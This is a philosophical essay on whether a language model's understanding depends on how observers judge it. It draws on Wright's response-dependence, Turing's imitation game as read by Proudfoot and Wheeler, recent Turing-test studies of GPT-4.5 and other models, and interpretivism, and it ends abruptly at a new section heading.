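# Whether a language model's understanding depends on how observers judge it

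## What it would mean for understanding to be like color or taste

People often say that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, understands a question, reasons through a problem or empathizes with a user. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a statement true. The truth might depend on what the model can do, how it works inside, or how people judge it. Many philosophers hold that a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight. Similarly, a model might understand because suitable observers would judge that it does.

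In May 2026, the biologist Richard Dawkins and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed publicly about whether Anthropic's model Claude had shown understanding. Dawkins had given Claude the text of a novel he was writing, and later asked whether it had read the first word before the last. Claude answered that it had read the whole book at once. When Dawkins asked whether it knew what "before" and "after" mean without experiencing one as earlier than the other, Claude compared itself to a map, which represents space accurately without travelling through it. In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* (2026), Dawkins credited Claude's remarks about the novel with "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he told it that it must be conscious. Marcus replied that this was mimicry. In *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, he applied to Claude what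 he had written four years earlier about a Google model, that such systems put words together "without any coherent understanding of the world behind them".

Dawkins and Marcus were arguing mainly about consciousness, and Marcus complains that Dawkins conflates it with intelligence. Even leaving consciousness aside, they agree on what Claude wrote but disagree about whether writing it required, or showed, any understanding.

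A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how engineers make one. The engineers have the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. After "To be or not to", a trained network gives "be" a high probability. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it acts as an assistant instead of just continuing text.

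None of this settles the dispute. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that engineers trained it to predict them. It also isn't safe to infer that a model understands time and maps from a good answer about them, because people have written a great deal about both and the model has learned from much of it.

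An attribution, as the term is used here, is a judgment that a system has some mental capacity or state. The attributions at issue are of understanding, reasoning and empathy. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so a model could understand English syntax but not a patient. Understanding also comes in degrees. Reasoning is the process of drawing conclusions from what supports them. Empathy involves responding to what another person feels and, on some views, feeling something of it oneself. A student can understand a proof she could never have reasoned her way to, and a fine logician can be unresponsive to other people's distress. An account that fits one attribution may therefore not fit the others.

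One way to try to avoid the dispute is to ask which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends. The paper finds "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" in current models. Its advice is sensible for someone deciding whether to use a model, but it still takes a side because it counts a certain kind of reliable performance as a kind of understanding. A critic like Marcus would first want to know how the model produced that performance.

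### Red and tasty

The thought that understanding depends on observers needs a more exact form. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, who uses it to interpret Alan Turing's view of intelligence, gives a general schema. In slightly simpler words:

> x is F if and only if observers O would judge x to be F in conditions C.

A property is response-dependent if it fits this schema and a thing has the property because of how the observers would respond. "Judge" here includes having sensations and feelings as well as reaching considered verdicts. Nearly all the difficulty is in specifying O and C.

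The philosopher Crispin Wright has specified both the observer and the viewing conditions for red, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains his account. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that outdoors, out of the shade, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must have normal eyesight, pay attention, know which object is in question, possess the concept of red and have no doubt that all these conditions are met. A tomato is red if and only if such an observer would judge it red under such conditions. Someone who is color-blind, or who looks at the tomato in a dim cellar, can be wrong about its color.

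"Normal" here means statistically normal among people as they actually are. Wright argues that if everyone went color-blind tomorrow, tomatoes need not change color, because the judgments that count are still those that people with our present eyesight would make. Color can therefore depend on human responses without changing whenever those responses do. By the same reasoning, if people generally became more credulous about chatbots, that would not give chatbots more understanding.

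The schema also needs a repair, which philosophers usually explain with a chameleon. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in the dark. To judge its color properly someone has to turn on the light, and in the light it turns green. By the simple schema the animal was green all along, since that is what a good observer would have judged, and yet it was red. Wright's solution is to move the conditions to the front:

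> If conditions C hold, then: x is red if and only if O judges x to be red.

This version leaves open what color the chameleon was in the dark. A similar question could arise for a language model, whose behavior depends heavily on its prompts. A long interview might bring out an ability the model had not shown before, and the repaired schema would not settle whether the model had understood the subject before the interview.

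Taste works differently. In the standard example, which appears in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob says that aubergines are tasty and Margaret says that they are not. They seem to disagree, and neither seems to be making a mistake. If O were "people with statistically normal palates", either Bob or Margaret would be wrong, which few people would want to say. It is more natural to let the standard vary with the judge, so that a food is tasty by judge J's standard if and only if J would enjoy it on trying it in ordinary circumstances. J can still be wrong about this, for instance because J has a cold or has never tried the food.

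Philosophers disagree about how language handles this variation. Contextualists think Bob means something like "tasty to me", which makes it hard to see what Margaret is denying. Relativists think the two are discussing the same claim, whose truth varies with the standard applied. Wright (2017), in *Talking with Vultures*, notes that recent relativism is a theory about how we talk rather than a metaphysical one. Realists hold that there is a fact about tastiness which Bob or Margaret has missed. *The tasty, the bold, and the beautiful* challenges the assumption, shared by most of the other participants, that the meaning of "tasty" involves an experiencer or standard at all.

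If Claude's understanding is like color, Dawkins and Marcus cannot both be right about it, and one should ask which of them, if either, was well placed to judge. If it is like taste, both could be right, each by his own standard, and saying that a model "understands" would be incomplete without saying whose standard is being used. Their disagreement fits color better, because Marcus thinks Dawkins made an error and gives reasons, whereas Margaret has no comparable case to make against Bob. This is fairly weak evidence, since people also give each other reasons when they disagree about films and wine.

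### Which side comes first

Even if the schema were true of understanding for some reasonable choice of observers, that alone would not make understanding response-dependent. A room is warmer than thirty degrees if and only if a good thermometer in it would show more than thirty, but the room's temperature does not depend on the thermometer's reading.

The classic statement of the problem is in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Cohen recounts in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety* that Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for murder and is sure that this is pious, so Socrates examines whether he knows what piety is. They agree that the gods love an action if and only if it is pious, but they disagree about why. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes an action pious, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because features of the action already make it pious. Wright calls this a difference about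 the order of determination, meaning whether the best judgments make something so or track what is so anyway. For Claude, the question is whether ideal judges would say that it understands because it does, or whether it understands because they would say so.

One of Wright's tests for telling the two apart is that the schema must be knowable a priori, meaning that anyone who has the concept could work out that it is true by reflection alone. He thinks red passes and shape fails. Whether a surface is roughly square depends on what measuring its sides and angles would show, and we learned only from experience that careful looking agrees with the ruler. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) explain why this matters. If the schema were true only as a matter of experience, we could conceive of its being false, with the best judges calling a thing F when it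 isn't. Anyone who can conceive of that already thinks of F as something the judges don't determine.

The other main test is that O and C must have real content. Wright rules out descriptions that amount to "whatever it takes to get it right", because any property would pass the test with them. For example, observers who are in a position to count the grains of sand on a beach correctly will count them correctly, but the number of grains does not depend on the counting.

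Together, the two tests make it hard to treat understanding as response-dependent. The ideal observer is the judge, actual or imagined, whose responses would determine whether a model understands. If the ideal observer is "an expert whom no imitation could fool", the schema is certainly true, but only because the description guarantees it. If the ideal observer is a fluent adult who questions the model for two days, the schema is no longer trivial, but it seems easy to conceive of such a person being fooled. Marcus thinks this happened to Dawkins, who conversed with the model over nearly two days. A defender of response-dependence needs a description that is demanding enough to make the schema true on reflection but doesn't just mean "someone who gets it right".

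The first of two further conditions is that the description of O and C must not presuppose facts about which things are F. Shape has trouble meeting this condition too, because one has to walk around an object to judge its shape, and the object must keep its shape in the meantime. Wright finds a worse difficulty with moral judgments, because one must already have settled some moral questions to say who is fit to judge that a remark was "culpably insensitive". The second condition is that nothing else better explains why the schema passes the other tests. For example, people are authoritative about their own pain because they feel it, not because their judgments create it.

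The 2004 notes report an objection by the philosopher Paul Boghossian that rests on the ban on presupposing the facts. A judgment is a mental state with a content, so an account on which judgments determine all facts about mental content already assumes some of those facts. The objection seems right against an account that covers every mind. It has less force against someone who makes only machines' understanding depend on human judges and takes the judges' own understanding for granted. But that person needs to explain why understanding should have one account for people and another for machines.

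Mark Johnston, who coined the term "response-dependence", raised a different objection to Wright's tests. We explain beliefs by facts, as when we say that John believes the tomato is red because it is red. If "the tomato is red" is a priori equivalent to "suitable observers would judge the tomato red", we should be able to substitute one for the other. The explanation then becomes that John judges the tomato red because suitable observers like John would judge it red, which explains nothing. "Dawkins thinks that Claude understands because it does understand" also sounds like a real explanation, whether or not it is true, and the same substitution would stop it from explaining anything. Nobody minds losing a similar explanation for "nauseating", so Johnston's argument doesn't threaten that concept. The argument assumes that a priori equivalents are interchangeable in explanations, which is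 plausible but open to question. It also applies to red as much as to understanding, so anyone who accepts the response-dependent view of color already has to reject it.

Physicalists about color reject that view. They hold that redness is a physical property of surfaces, roughly a way of reflecting light, and that normal eyes detect it. Philip Pettit takes a position in between, proposing that our concept of red refers to whichever property causes red sensations in normal observers, and he leaves open what that property is. Wheeler accordingly distinguishes two models of response-dependence. On the transparency model, being red is just a matter of drawing the right response. On the reference-fixing model, the responses pick out a property, and the underlying nature of that property then determines which things have it, much as people first identified water by its look and feel and later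 found that being H2O is what makes something water. So "understanding is like color" could mean two things. On the transparency model, a language model that drew all the right judgments would have to understand, but on the reference-fixing model it could still fail to understand if it lacked whatever property the judgments had picked out in other cases.

### Constitution and evidence

Millière and Buckner trace much of the disagreement among experts to assumptions, often unstated, about which evidence is relevant. One basic assumption concerns the difference between constitution (what a capacity consists in) and evidence (what merely indicates that it is present). Chen and colleagues build this distinction into a five-step procedure for checking claims about machine understanding. They illustrate the distinction with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given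 time.

The program LOOK-UP finds its answers in a table of observed falls. The program EQUATION computes the distance an object falls with the formula d = ½gt², which comes from Newton's laws, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On a hypothetical test, LOOK-UP is right for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance and the table records real falls. Two scientists accept all these facts but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. One thinks that test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding. The other thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time.

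More testing of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because both sides accept the scores. A response-dependent account would introduce a third position, on which the score and the formula matter only through their effect on suitable judges. The verdict would then depend on what conditions C allow the judges to see. Judges who see only the test results may well favor LOOK-UP, while judges who can read the two programs will probably favor EQUATION. The dispute over Claude is partly similar, since Dawkins judged from the conversation and Marcus objects that one cannot judge from outputs without investigating the mechanism.

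The two scientists' views correspond to the main rivals of response-dependence. On a functionalist account, a capacity consists in what a system is disposed to do and the roles its internal states play, whatever the system is made of. On the purely dispositional version, which Chen and colleagues call ability-based, it consists in the dispositions alone.

On a mechanistic account, a capacity requires particular kinds of internal representation or computation, so two systems could behave alike and only one of them understand. Chen and colleagues call such accounts model-based. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach. It credits a small network that plays the board game Othello with understanding the state of the board, because the network builds an internal representation of the squares and updates it during play.

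Both accounts have the same order of determination as Socrates's. Whether Claude understands "before" and "after" is a fact about Claude that Dawkins and Marcus can at best detect.

In practice the two accounts overlap considerably. EQUATION gives about 30.6 meters for a fall of 2.5 seconds, while LOOK-UP has no answer if its table has entries only for whole seconds. Someone who cares only about abilities therefore also has a reason to prefer EQUATION, provided that understanding includes coping with new cases. Likewise, an internal representation that contributes nothing to a system's abilities is a poor candidate for understanding. We would hesitate to say that a person understands gravitation if her brain encoded Newton's law but she constantly misapplied it. Researchers tested whether the Othello network's representation of individual squares affects its choice of moves by altering that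 representation and measuring how much this lowered the probability of the move it had favored. A functionalist who counts the roles of internal states also has to look inside the system, and some philosophers combine abilities and representations in a hybrid account.

The accounts differ on systems that produce the right behavior by the wrong process. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a vast database of all possible exchanges. Someone who considers only conversational dispositions has to grant that the machine understands, while someone with a mechanistic account can deny it. A functionalist who includes the roles of internal states can also deny it, because stored strings of text do not interact as beliefs and inferences do. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not machines of this kind, because the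 models have a limited capacity to memorize and, although they memorize some passages word for word, they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They may still succeed mostly on tasks close to their training examples, which would put them somewhere between LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

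## Turing's test read as a response-dependent criterion

Alan Turing titled the last part of a 1948 report "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote there that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict what it does, or if we see little plan in it, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person could therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not.

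Turing then described an experiment he had already tried in a rougher form. A weak chess player sits in one room and plays against an opponent in another. The opponent is either a second weak player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move from written rules, as a computer would. According to Turing, the first player may have trouble telling which one he is playing.

The better-known version, from 1950, replaces chess with conversation on almost any topic. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a computer takes the man's part and tries to pass for human, while a human competitor tells the truth. The computer does well if interrogators choose wrongly at least as often as they did with the man and the woman. Turing proposed replacing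 the question "Can machines think?" with whether a computer could do well in this game.

### Proudfoot's criterion

It isn't obvious why the second question should stand in for the first. Commentators have usually given one of two explanations. The behaviorist explanation is that thinking just is producing the right behavior, which the game tests for. The inductive explanation, which the philosopher James Moor defends, is that humanlike behavior is good evidence of humanlike information processing inside. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2020) rejects both in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*.

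Proudfoot's main argument against behaviorism comes from the design of the game. Someone who wanted to test a machine's behavior could set it a series of tasks, without deception or a human competitor. An interrogator would make such a test less reliable, since his mistakes might show only that he was gullible or that the programmer was lucky. The design makes sense if the criterion is the interrogator's response. Proudfoot concludes that "emotional" was Turing's word for what philosophers now call response-dependent. The game then fills in the general schema, with the interrogator as the observer O and the rules of the game as the conditions C.

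The interrogator has to be average, meaning not an expert on machines. Turing made this a rule in a 1952 radio discussion, and his 1948 remark explains why. People who can follow how a machine reaches its answers tend to stop calling it intelligent, however good the answers are. Turing said that once we can see cause and effect working in a brain, we regard what it does as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

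Turing also granted that an intelligent machine might fail the test. Proudfoot therefore treats success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, which gives only half of the schema's "if and only if".

Her last restriction, to the actual world, excludes machines that we can imagine but nobody could build, such as Block's database of every possible conversation. Turing's colleague Max Newman gave a similar example in the 1952 discussion. He said that one could take an hour or so to write a program that found the best move in chess by analyzing every possible continuation, but the program would take thousands of millions of years to run.

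Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, puts these parts together. With the clauses in a slightly different order, the criterion is:

> A computer is intelligent (or thinks) if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted computer-imitates-human game in the actual world.

"Unrestricted" means the conversation can turn to almost any subject. Wheeler points to a footnote in her earlier work, which adds that to succeed, the computer must mislead the interrogator at least as often as the man did when he imitated the woman.

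Proudfoot finds the same pattern in Turing's remarks on free will, where a response again matters only when the right person has it in the right conditions. Turing replaced the question of whether a machine can originate anything with whether it can surprise us. The surprise that counts is a teacher's, when a machine that learns does something interesting that nobody taught it. Turing didn't count every surprise, and admitted that machines often surprised him only because he had calculated carelessly.

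The textual evidence for this reading is good but not conclusive. Turing's 1948 sentence concerns when we *regard* something as intelligent, so he might only have been describing our habits. Wheeler suggests reading "regard" as "rightly regard", which he thinks is reasonable in context. The philosopher Peter Millican instead thinks Turing was warning against prejudice. Turing did sometimes use "emotional" in that sense. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, notes that in the same report he dismissed religious objections to thinking machines and wounded human pride as "purely emotional". She replies to Millican in the 2022 paper that a machine succeeds in the game by getting the interrogator to imagine intelligence in it. That would be a strange rule if imagining intelligence were the error to avoid.

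### Is the criterion subjective, or a kind of poll?

Bernardo Gonçalves, another interpreter of Turing, objects that a response-dependent criterion has no scientific value. He calls a decision objective only if it depends solely on the object's properties, as measured by a scientific instrument. He also predicts that engineers who adopted the criterion would build machines simply to deceive, so "mechanical parrots" would pass.

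Proudfoot accepts that, on her reading, intelligence is not independent of minds. But she argues that Turing designed the game to make judgments objective in another sense, free from personal bias. He hid the machine so that its appearance would not prejudice interrogators against it. The human competitor guards against the opposite bias, our tendency to see a mind in anything that replies to us. Over enough games, that tendency should affect the interrogators' view of both contestants equally. Interrogators also dislike the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person, and they were extremely suspicious in early rounds of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. Proudfoot sees no reason to think that a program built only to deceive would do better than other programs.

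Shlomo Danziger offers a reading close to Diane Proudfoot's, on which a machine is intelligent if society comes to perceive it as intelligent. Proudfoot replies that Turing called it "absurd" to settle whether machines can think by "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll". Turing also expected people who learned how a machine had done something clever to say that it hadn't been thinking after all, so he had little reason to let them decide.

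This reply is right about Turing, but the game is more like a poll than it sounds. Its result is still a percentage of ordinary people, but unlike people in a poll, each of them has questioned a machine and a human side by side without knowing which was which. Wright's account of red is similarly selective, since it counts only the judgments people make in good light.

### Wheeler's objection

Wheeler agrees with Proudfoot that Turing held a response-dependent view, but thinks Turing held the reference-fixing model rather than the transparency model Proudfoot attributes to him. If red fits the transparency model, nothing a physicist later discovered about a tomato's skin could show that it hadn't been red. On the reference-fixing model, a thing's underlying nature determines whether the term applies to it, as being H2O determines whether something is water.

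A thing can then have the underlying nature without producing the usual responses, or the reverse. Wright imagines a tiny sample of H2O in Siberia that never looks or feels like water to anyone, and we would still call it water. Fool's gold produces the same responses as gold but isn't gold. For intelligence, Wheeler takes the underlying nature to be a computational profile, a way of processing information that systems made of quite different materials could share.

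Proudfoot considers it anachronistic to ask whether Turing meant his view to apply to the concept of intelligence or to the property, which is roughly the choice between the two models. Wheeler argues that Proudfoot has chosen anyway, because she holds that evidence about a machine's inner computation is not evidence of intelligence. If intelligence had an underlying computational nature, such evidence would count, just as finding H2O is evidence of water. Wheeler concludes that Proudfoot must have the transparency model in mind.

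He gives two main reasons to prefer the reference-fixing model. One is that the transparency model threatens to be circular. It can explain a tomato's color by people's sensations without circularity, because there is nothing red about having a sensation. But an interrogator who judges that a machine is intelligent uses intelligence to do so, so the model would explain intelligence by appeal to intelligent judgments. On the reference-fixing model, the judgments only help us find intelligence and don't define it.

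Wheeler claims only that this is a threat, and Proudfoot can partly avoid it because her criterion applies only to computers, so it doesn't try to explain what makes the interrogators intelligent. But she would then have to say why machines need a different account from people, a problem that also came up with Boghossian's objection to Wright.

His other reason is that we may want to take back an attribution of intelligence. Suppose a computer passes the test and engineers then discover that it works in a way nobody would count as thinking. On the transparency model, it remains intelligent because it appeared so to the right people in the right conditions. On the reference-fixing model, passing only provisionally classed it as intelligent, on the presumption that it had the right computational profile. We can withdraw the attribution once that presumption proves false.

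The reference-fixing model also makes better sense of mistakes. Turing plainly thought that an expert is wrong if she refuses to call any machine intelligent just because she understands its program. On the transparency model, her only mistake is disagreeing with people who know less than she does. Wheeler finds this uncomfortable, and on his reference-fixing model she has missed a fact about the machine.

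This makes Wheeler's view more plausible than the transparency model as an account of intelligence, but Wheeler's view fits less well with some of what Turing accepted. In the 1952 discussion, Newman said that the test doesn't allow anyone to "go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and Turing did not object. Anyone who withdraws an attribution of intelligence because of how a machine works is criticising its method in this way.

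Wheeler's view also gives up much of what made response-dependence distinctive. He concedes that once observers' responses can fail to match a system's underlying nature, the link between the two probably no longer meets Wright's condition of being knowable a priori. The system's inner workings ultimately determine whether it is intelligent, much as they do on a mechanistic account, and the interrogators only indicate which systems to include for the time being. Proudfoot may not hold the pure transparency model either. In 2014 she wrote that an entity's response-independent qualities are part of what makes it intelligent, and in her 2022 paper she promises a reply to Wheeler.

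### Language models in the game

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tried the game with models that were current when they began, and released their first results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. An interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of only eight messages.

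The researchers gave some models brief instructions saying they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. For other models, the researchers added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included OpenAI's GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

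| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

An interrogator guessing at random would pick the model as the human 50 percent of the time. Interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than they picked the actual human. They could not reliably tell LLaMa-3.1 with the persona from a person. They picked GPT-4.5 half as often when it had no persona.

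That drop weakens Proudfoot's reply about machines built to deceive. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate by giving it instructions on how to seem human, without adding any knowledge or reasoning ability. But ELIZA's low score supports her view that a machine won't do very well in the test with canned tricks alone.

Interrogators' knowledge of AI seems to have made little difference. Jones and Bergen asked them how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots, and neither answer predicted their accuracy. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found the same among 50 people who read transcripts of earlier conversations, each with a single witness, and judged whether the witness was human. These readers judged GPT-4o with a slangy persona to be human 84% of the time, more often than they did real people. They judged 60% of all witnesses correctly,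 compared with 64% for the interrogators who had held the conversations, but the difference was not significant. So choosing their own questions helped the interrogators surprisingly little, even though that freedom seems essential to an unrestricted game.

Both studies relied on participants' reports of their own knowledge, and neither set out to recruit specialists. They also measured whether knowledge helps people tell a machine from a person, while Turing worried that knowing how a machine works makes people less willing to call it intelligent.

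The five-minute limit comes from Turing's prediction that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction is not part of his criterion. Jones and Bergen later repeated their test with 205 new participants, who had to use a full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 along with LLaMa-3.1. Across the five- and fifteen-minute tests, three systems were judged to be the human at least 50% of the time when suitably prompted.

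An earlier test had the opposite result. In January 2025, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues reported in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* on 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit and excluded interrogators from computer science and philosophy departments. All but one of the interrogators identified the machine. In another 37 games, a man imitated a woman, and only 16 interrogators chose correctly. The men therefore succeeded in 57% of their games and the computer in 3%. The paper quotes Turing's 1952 estimate that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass, but the researchers did not venture an estimate of their own.

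The model, the prompt and the time limit could each partly explain why this result differs so much from Jones and Bergen's. The time limit seems the least likely explanation, because the games with GPT-4-Turbo lasted about 14 minutes on average, and models have since passed 15-minute tests. The prompt probably mattered more, because Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer formally in no more than two sentences, which is nearly the opposite of the slangy persona.

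A newer model has passed with a prompt that it wrote itself. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They gave the model the participants' description of the experiment and had it write instructions for playing the part. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. The 36 games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is about what guessing would produce. However, 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges had a modest ability to spot the machine.

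In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said of the American study that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. In the Finnish study, ChatGPT 5.2 apparently worked this out well enough to appear humanlike.

Of these three-party studies, only the one by Temtsin and colleagues included the game in which a man imitates a woman, which Proudfoot's criterion requires. The other two compared the machine with chance. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that chance could replace the baseline, since their interrogators' 43% accuracy in that game did not differ significantly from 50%. But 37 games are too few to rule out a difference of about ten points, and the choice of baseline can change whether a model passes. If men in San Diego had also succeeded 57% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 with its persona would have passed among the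 Prolific participants and failed among the undergraduates. GPT-4.5 would have passed in both groups. Strictly, no model in these studies has been shown to meet the criterion, though GPT-4.5 very probably would have.

### Passing for human and appearing to think

Interrogators in these games had to say which witness was human, whereas the criterion requires the machine to appear intelligent. Wheeler takes Proudfoot to treat these as the same response, so that within the game, appearing intelligent just means misleading the interrogator often enough. There is some reason to equate them, since anyone who takes a machine for a person will also suppose that it thinks, as people do.

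But that supposition rests on a mistake about what the machine is. Someone who takes a wax apple for a real one will think it is edible and red. When she learns that it is wax, she will stop thinking it is edible but still think it is red. To find out which of these judgments the interrogator's resembles, we would have to reveal which witness was the machine and then ask whether it still seemed to think. Proudfoot could object that revealing the machine would bring back the prejudice that hiding it prevents. But people can credit a machine with understanding even when they know what it is, as Dawkins did with Claude.

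The interrogators' reasons also suggest that the two responses differ. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When explaining their verdicts, interrogators cited style and the flow of the conversation much more often than knowledge or reasoning. One picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable. Turing had compared the game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion", but these interrogators mostly didn't use the game to examine witnesses. In the UC San Diego release, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

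Segersven and Henttonen go further and treat the game as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. In their games, judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, partly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. But they point out that passing as a member normally takes knowledge that people acquire only by living in a community, so fluent conversation is more than surface mimicry. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a model used the right slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Passing for human may well require some kinds of understanding, but a pass after eight messages of small talk is little reason to think a model understands physics or a patient.

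If we nevertheless accept passing for human as the right response, the two models of response-dependence have different consequences. On the transparency model, GPT-4.5 with its persona is intelligent because it passes, and no discovery about how it produces its replies could show otherwise. Without the persona it fails, but failure proves nothing, so the criterion leaves open whether it thinks. It is hard to believe that an instruction to be introverted and use slang could make a system intelligent. If a defender replies that GPT-4.5 could think all along and the persona only allowed people to notice, she takes Socrates's side against Euthyphro, because the interrogators are then detecting something that was already there. She could instead say that being intelligent consists in being able to appear so under some suitable prompt, but she would then have to explain which prompts are suitable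 without just meaning "those that bring out real intelligence".

On the reference-fixing model, a pass is a reason to count GPT-4.5 provisionally as a thinker, subject to what researchers find inside it. The final verdict depends on which cases fixed the reference of "thinking". If they were mostly human beings, a model that works very differently from a brain could turn out not to think, just as fool's gold is not gold. It could still qualify if what human thinkers share is a fairly abstract way of processing information. Wheeler doesn't say which computational profile that would be, and until someone does, even a perfect score in the imitation game supports only a provisional attribution.

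## Interpretivism and the comparison of beliefs with colors

The interrogators in Turing's game had to judge whether a witness was human. Interpretivists ask instead whether a system's behavior makes sense if we take it to have particular beliefs and desires. They hold that to have a mental state is to be correctly interpretable as having it, so a machine could have beliefs even if nobody would mistake it for a person.

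Byrne's *Interpretivism* recounts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent could try to predict the computer's next move from its physical makeup or its design, but in practice the machine is too complicated. The opponent does much better by treating it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this the intentional stance. By 1979 he was claiming that being a believer is nothing more than being "reliably predictable via the intentional strategy", and that a system believes whatever its most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

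Donald Davidson imagined a Radical Interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language or what he believes. She has to work out both what he means and what he believes using only many observations, such as that he said "es regnet" while it was raining. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could know about the speaker's beliefs "is all there is to learn".

This view is appealing in large part because we judge what our friends believe from what they say and do, without examining their brains. If a friend says her train leaves at six, packs in time for it and runs to the station, it is hard to imagine a discovery about her neurons that would show she had never believed it left at six. It is also hard to make sense of a belief that would make no difference to anything a person did, said, thought or felt in any circumstances.

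Byrne adds that interpretivism would explain how minds depend on matter without defining belief in physical terms. An ideal interpreter would not interpret two people differently unless they or their surroundings differed physically. If her verdicts match the facts about what people believe, two people cannot differ in what they believe without such a physical difference.

### The Ideal Interpreter

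Byrne turns the view into an explicit claim about ideal judgment. His Ideal Interpreter is an idealized human being who can discover exactly what anyone believes and desires. Slightly simplified, his formula is:

> x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would attribute that belief to x.

Interpretivism is the claim that every statement of this form is true a priori. The formula is a case of the general schema, with the Ideal Interpreter as the observer O, and it comes with restrictions like Wright's. We can't define the Ideal Interpreter as someone who is always right about beliefs, or include people's beliefs in the information she starts with.

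Dennett's and Davidson's views require different interpreters. Byrne calls the one who fits Dennett's view the Homely Interpreter. She follows the unspoken rules we all use to work out what someone believes, but she never misapplies them or loses concentration. She knows every non-mental fact that ordinary people would consider relevant, including details like blinking and reddening ears. Davidson's Radical Interpreter has less data and uses a method that nobody uses in everyday life.

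An interpretivist can also tell the interpreter how a system works inside. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer holds a vast list of what a typical human would do given any history and any stimulation, so the body behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke denies that it has beliefs. Byrne finds this debatable, but an interpretivist who agrees with Peacocke could let the interpreter know what controls the body. The same step would deal with Block's database of conversations. Dennett and Davidson think the interpreter doesn't need to look inside the head. Letting her look also has a drawback, because the more her verdict depends on what she finds there, the closer interpretivism comes to a mechanistic account.

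Byrne's formula leaves open whether a person's beliefs determine the interpreter's judgments or the other way round. He sees no reason to treat either side of the "if and only if" as more basic, and the right-hand side already mentions an interpreter with beliefs of her own. He therefore denies that interpretivism is a theory of what constitutes facts about belief. This partly avoids Boghossian's objection, since an account that doesn't try to explain where all beliefs come from can take the interpreter's beliefs for granted. But it also means that Byrne's interpretivist claims only that a person's beliefs necessarily match what an ideal interpreter would judge them to be. To make belief response-dependent in the full sense, the interpretivist would have to add that people have their beliefs because of how interpreters would judge them.

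### Beliefs and colors

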